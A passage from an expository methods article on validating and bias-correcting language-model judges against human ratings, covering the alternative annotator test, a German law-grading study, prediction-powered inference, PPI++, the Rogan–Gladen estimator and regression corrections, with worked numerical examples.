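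Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten data sets, and on nine of the data sets at least one model passed with some prompt. One task was to sort word associations, such as *shark–sharp*, into 16 types of relation. Kent and Rosanoff had given up on this kind of sorting because observers disagreed, and two crowd workers still chose the same type only 33 percent of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority on 38 percent of the pairs, yet it passed with an ω of .5. On MT-Bench it matched the majority on 68 percent of comparisons but did not win against any of the three experts. A model's percentage of agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same task.

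The test is also weak when one label dominates. In one set of summary ratings, the majority rating for factual consistency was 5 out of 5 for 89 percent of items. A model that answered 5 every time would tie on most items and pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

A model can also pass the test and still give a wrong average. Suppose a person mislabels 20 percent of outputs, half in each direction, while a model mislabels 12 percent, always by calling a bad output good. The model should do well on the test because it is right more often. But over 1,000 outputs, the person's mistakes roughly cancel out, while the model overstates the share of good outputs by 12 percentage points.

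A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require the same people to label every item, a condition that crowdsourced data rarely meet. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the three falls. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items, and a model passes if disagreement reliably rises by less than 10 percent. For instance, if agreement among people is .60, agreement with the model included has to stay above .56.

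Across 201 pairings of a judge with a data set, the judge passed 35 percent of the time, or 47 percent when each judge used its best prompt. The higher figure is slightly inflated, because trying several prompts gives a judge several chances to pass. About 100 items were often enough. On a set of images with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

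Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when chance-corrected agreement among the human raters is below .2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when agreement fell below .1, because there was almost no agreement left for random answers to reduce. The test also can't detect errors that the model shares with the human raters.

### A judge that passed only on human writing

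When a language model passes a check against human ratings, the result applies to the kind of item in the sample. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model judges on exam-style cases in German law. The sample had 15 cases with three solutions each, one by a person working alone, one by a person with AI help and one by a language model. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing where it came from, and the person who wrote the case also graded it.

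Their main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, looked good by the usual measures. Its scores correlated at .76 with the reviewers' average, and its average score was almost identical to theirs. Nagl and colleagues then used a version of the alternative annotator test for a single expert, which compares how close the judge and each reviewer come to one trusted grade, here the author's. The judge won against three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions (ω = .60) and passed, but it won against none on model-written solutions (ω = .00).

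LLM judges mostly grade text written by language models, so a developer who validated this judge on students' work would have approved it for a task on which it failed.

The difference between .60 and .00 is less certain than it looks. The 15 model-written solutions got three reviews each, split among five reviewers, so the judge and any one reviewer had only about nine solutions in common. With so few, even a judge exactly as good as the reviewers would usually fail. The pass is also uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for ω runs from .15 to .95. Better evidence of a real decline is that the judge's correlation with the reviewers was only .64 on model-written solutions, and that all six judges in the study had lower winning rates on them.

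### Correcting an average

The alternative annotator test gives a yes-or-no answer. To estimate an average, such as a chatbot's pass rate, a researcher can use an imperfect judge and correct for its bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for this, based on a technique from survey sampling.

Write *f* for the judge's verdict on an output and *y* for the human verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For any output, *y* = *f* + (*y* − *f*). The average of *y* is therefore the average of *f* plus the average of *y* − *f*. The judge can supply *f* for every output at little cost. People are needed only to estimate the average of *y* − *f*, which they can do on a random calibration sample:

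estimate = judge's mean on all items + mean of (human − judge) on the calibration sample

Suppose a judge passes 72 percent of 1,000 outputs. People and the judge both label another 100, drawn at random from the same source. The judge passes 74 of these and people pass 66. Only the judge passes 12, and only people pass 4. The human-minus-judge difference is −1 for 12 outputs, +1 for 4 and 0 for the other 84, which averages −.08. The estimated human pass rate is .72 − .08, or .64.

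The uncertainty has two sources, the 100 differences and the 1,000 verdicts. The differences have a variance of .16 − .08², or .1536, and the verdicts have a variance of .72 × .28, so the standard error is

√(.1536/100 + .72 × .28/1000) = .042

The 66 human passes alone give an estimate of .66, with a standard error of √(.66 × .34/100), or .047. Using the judge therefore helped only a little. The judge's uncorrected verdicts give a 95 percent confidence interval of .69 to .75, which is much narrower than the corrected interval of .56 to .72 but does not contain the corrected estimate.

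A refinement called PPI++ uses the judge's verdicts more efficiently:

estimate = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on all items − judge's mean on the calibration sample)

In the example, the judge passed 74 percent of the calibration sample but only 72 percent of the 1,000 outputs. The sample probably contained slightly better outputs than usual, so the human mean of .66 is probably slightly too high. The weight λ determines how far to lower it. A weight of 1 gives the earlier estimate of .64, and a weight of 0 leaves the human mean unchanged. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match people's, and here it is about .62, which gives an estimate of .65 with a standard error of .038.

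Epidemiologists have long used another correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. It starts from the judge's error rates. In the example, the judge passed 62 of the 66 outputs that people passed (.94) and 12 of the 34 that people failed (.35). If these rates hold for all outputs, the true pass rate is

(.72 − .35) / (.94 − .35) = .63

The standard error is about .063, larger than it would be without the judge, because dividing by a number below 1 magnifies every error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples even the simple version of prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this estimator.

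### How many labels does a judge save?

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between human and judge labels, and on how many more items the judge has scored than people have. Arawjo gives a formula for the effective number of human labels:

effective labels = *n* / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

where *n* is the number of human labels and *N* is the total number of items. In the example ρ² is .40, *n* is 100 and *N* is 1,100, so the 100 labels are worth 157. However many outputs the judge scores, they can't be worth more than 100/(1 − .40), or 167.

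This table gives the number of labels a study needs to estimate a pass rate of .66 with a standard error of .02, if the judge scores a practically unlimited number of outputs.

| ρ² | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (no judge) | 561 |
| .2 | 449 |
| .4 | 337 |
| .6 | 224 |
| .8 | 112 |

The share of labels saved is ρ². Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least .4, which corresponds to a κ of about .6 for pass–fail labels, and advises against using a judge at all if ρ² is below .2. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and never fewer than 15.

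GPT-4o's valence ratings correlated with the 13,915-word norms at .90, so ρ² is .81 and each human-rated word could count for about five. For arousal the correlation was .74, and each would count for about two. But these gains apply only to averages over many words, such as the mean valence of a vocabulary. The correction doesn't show which words the model rated wrongly, so it can't produce norms for individual words. A related method predicts the model's error on each item from the item's properties and subtracts it, but that works only if the calibration sample is large enough to show how the errors depend on those properties.

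Using models to predict what people will do has brought much smaller gains than using them to label text might. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, which corresponds to a ρ² of about .12. They also point out that once researchers have enough human data to estimate a model's bias well, those data may already answer the question.

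### How the correction fails

The method assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes, in the same proportions, on the calibration sample as on the other items. A random sample makes this likely, but a convenience sample may not. Suppose that half of all outputs are long, and that the judge's pass rate is 15 points too high for long outputs and 1 point too high for short ones. Its overall bias is 8 points. If the raters prefer to label short outputs, and 80 of their 100 labels are for these, the estimated bias will be .8 × 1 + .2 × 15, or 3.8 points, and the corrected pass rate will be .68 instead of .64. Collecting more labels in the same way would narrow the confidence interval without removing this error.

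Researchers can still label some kinds of output more often, as long as they set the probabilities themselves and weight the labels accordingly. Here each long output would count 2.5 times (.5/.2) and each short one .625 times (.5/.8), which restores the estimate of 8 points.

Adjusting the judge on the calibration sample also spoils the sample. If a developer reads the disagreements and rewrites the prompt until they disappear, the judge will look more accurate on those items than on the rest. Arawjo therefore recommends tuning the judge on separate data. Even perfect agreement on a small sample does not prove that the judge is always right. A judge that is wrong on 10 percent of outputs has about a 4 percent chance of matching people on all 30 items in a random sample, and the correction would then be calculated as if the judge made no errors.

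A random sample of human-rated outputs is no longer suitable for correcting a judge's bias once the outputs change, because the bias may change too. Suppose a developer has estimated that the judge overstates the old system's pass rate by 8 points, and that the corrected rate is 64 percent. The judge passes 74 percent of a new system's outputs, so reusing the old correction gives 66 percent, which looks like an improvement. If the new system's style has raised the bias to 14 points, the true rate is 60 percent and the new system is worse.

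Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better with Qwen's. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

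PPI++ with separate calibration labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points, and its confidence interval did not include the true 4.8. Using a second judge gave a similar overestimate. Since the estimate depends mostly on the labelled answers when a judge is this poor, both results may come from one unlucky sample. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model, and making weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between models.

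Finally, the correction moves the estimate towards the human labels, so it also reproduces the raters' shared biases, such as a preference for long answers or the dislike of certain politicians that the Polish students may have had. Careless mistakes can also bias the estimate. If the true pass rate is .64 and raters flip 10 percent of their labels at random, the human pass rate will be .64 × .9 + .36 × .1, or about .61. It is often worth spending part of the budget on improving the labels rather than collecting more.

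### Correcting a regression coefficient

Correcting a judge's mean score does not correct the relationship between its scores and other variables. If a judge scores long answers too highly, subtracting 8 points from its average does not remove that bias, so a regression of its scores on length will still give the wrong slope.

The remedy is to correct the equation that defines the coefficient. In a linear regression with standardised variables, the slope *b* is the value that makes the average of *x* × (*y* − *bx*) equal zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate this average with the model's labels on all items, add the average change from switching to human labels on the calibration sample, and find the *b* that makes the total zero. For a linear regression this essentially means adding two slopes:

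corrected slope = slope of the judge's scores + slope of (human − judge) on the calibration sample

The same approach works for logistic regression and many other statistics, with a different equation in each case.

Suppose that a judge's scores for 1,000 answers rise by .30 standard deviations for each standard deviation of length. On 100 randomly chosen answers, the human-minus-judge difference falls by .20. The corrected slope is .10. If the scatter around the two lines is .9 and .6, its standard error is

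√(.9²/1000 + .6²/100) = .066

The judge's uncorrected slope is more than ten standard errors from zero, while the corrected slope is 1.5 standard errors from zero. The calibration sample needs to contain answers of very different lengths, because answers of similar length would provide almost no information about how the judge's error changes with length. For the same reason, comparing groups requires human labels in every group.

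Psychologists more often need the reverse, with the rating as the predictor and something like response time as the outcome. If a proxy correlates at .80 with human ratings and at .30 with response time, the correlation between human ratings and response time could be anywhere from −.33 to .81. Collecting human ratings for a random sample of the words can narrow that range. The researcher standardizes all three variables, then multiplies each sampled word's human-minus-proxy difference by its response time. If these products average −.20, the correlation between human ratings and response time is about .30 − .20, or .10. With 300 words the standard error is roughly .04, which puts the correlation between about .03 and .17. Rating 300 words takes far less work than rating a whole vocabulary. Because the researcher chose the words at random, this method also requires no assumption about why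 the other ratings are missing, unlike imputation for words that nobody chose to rate.
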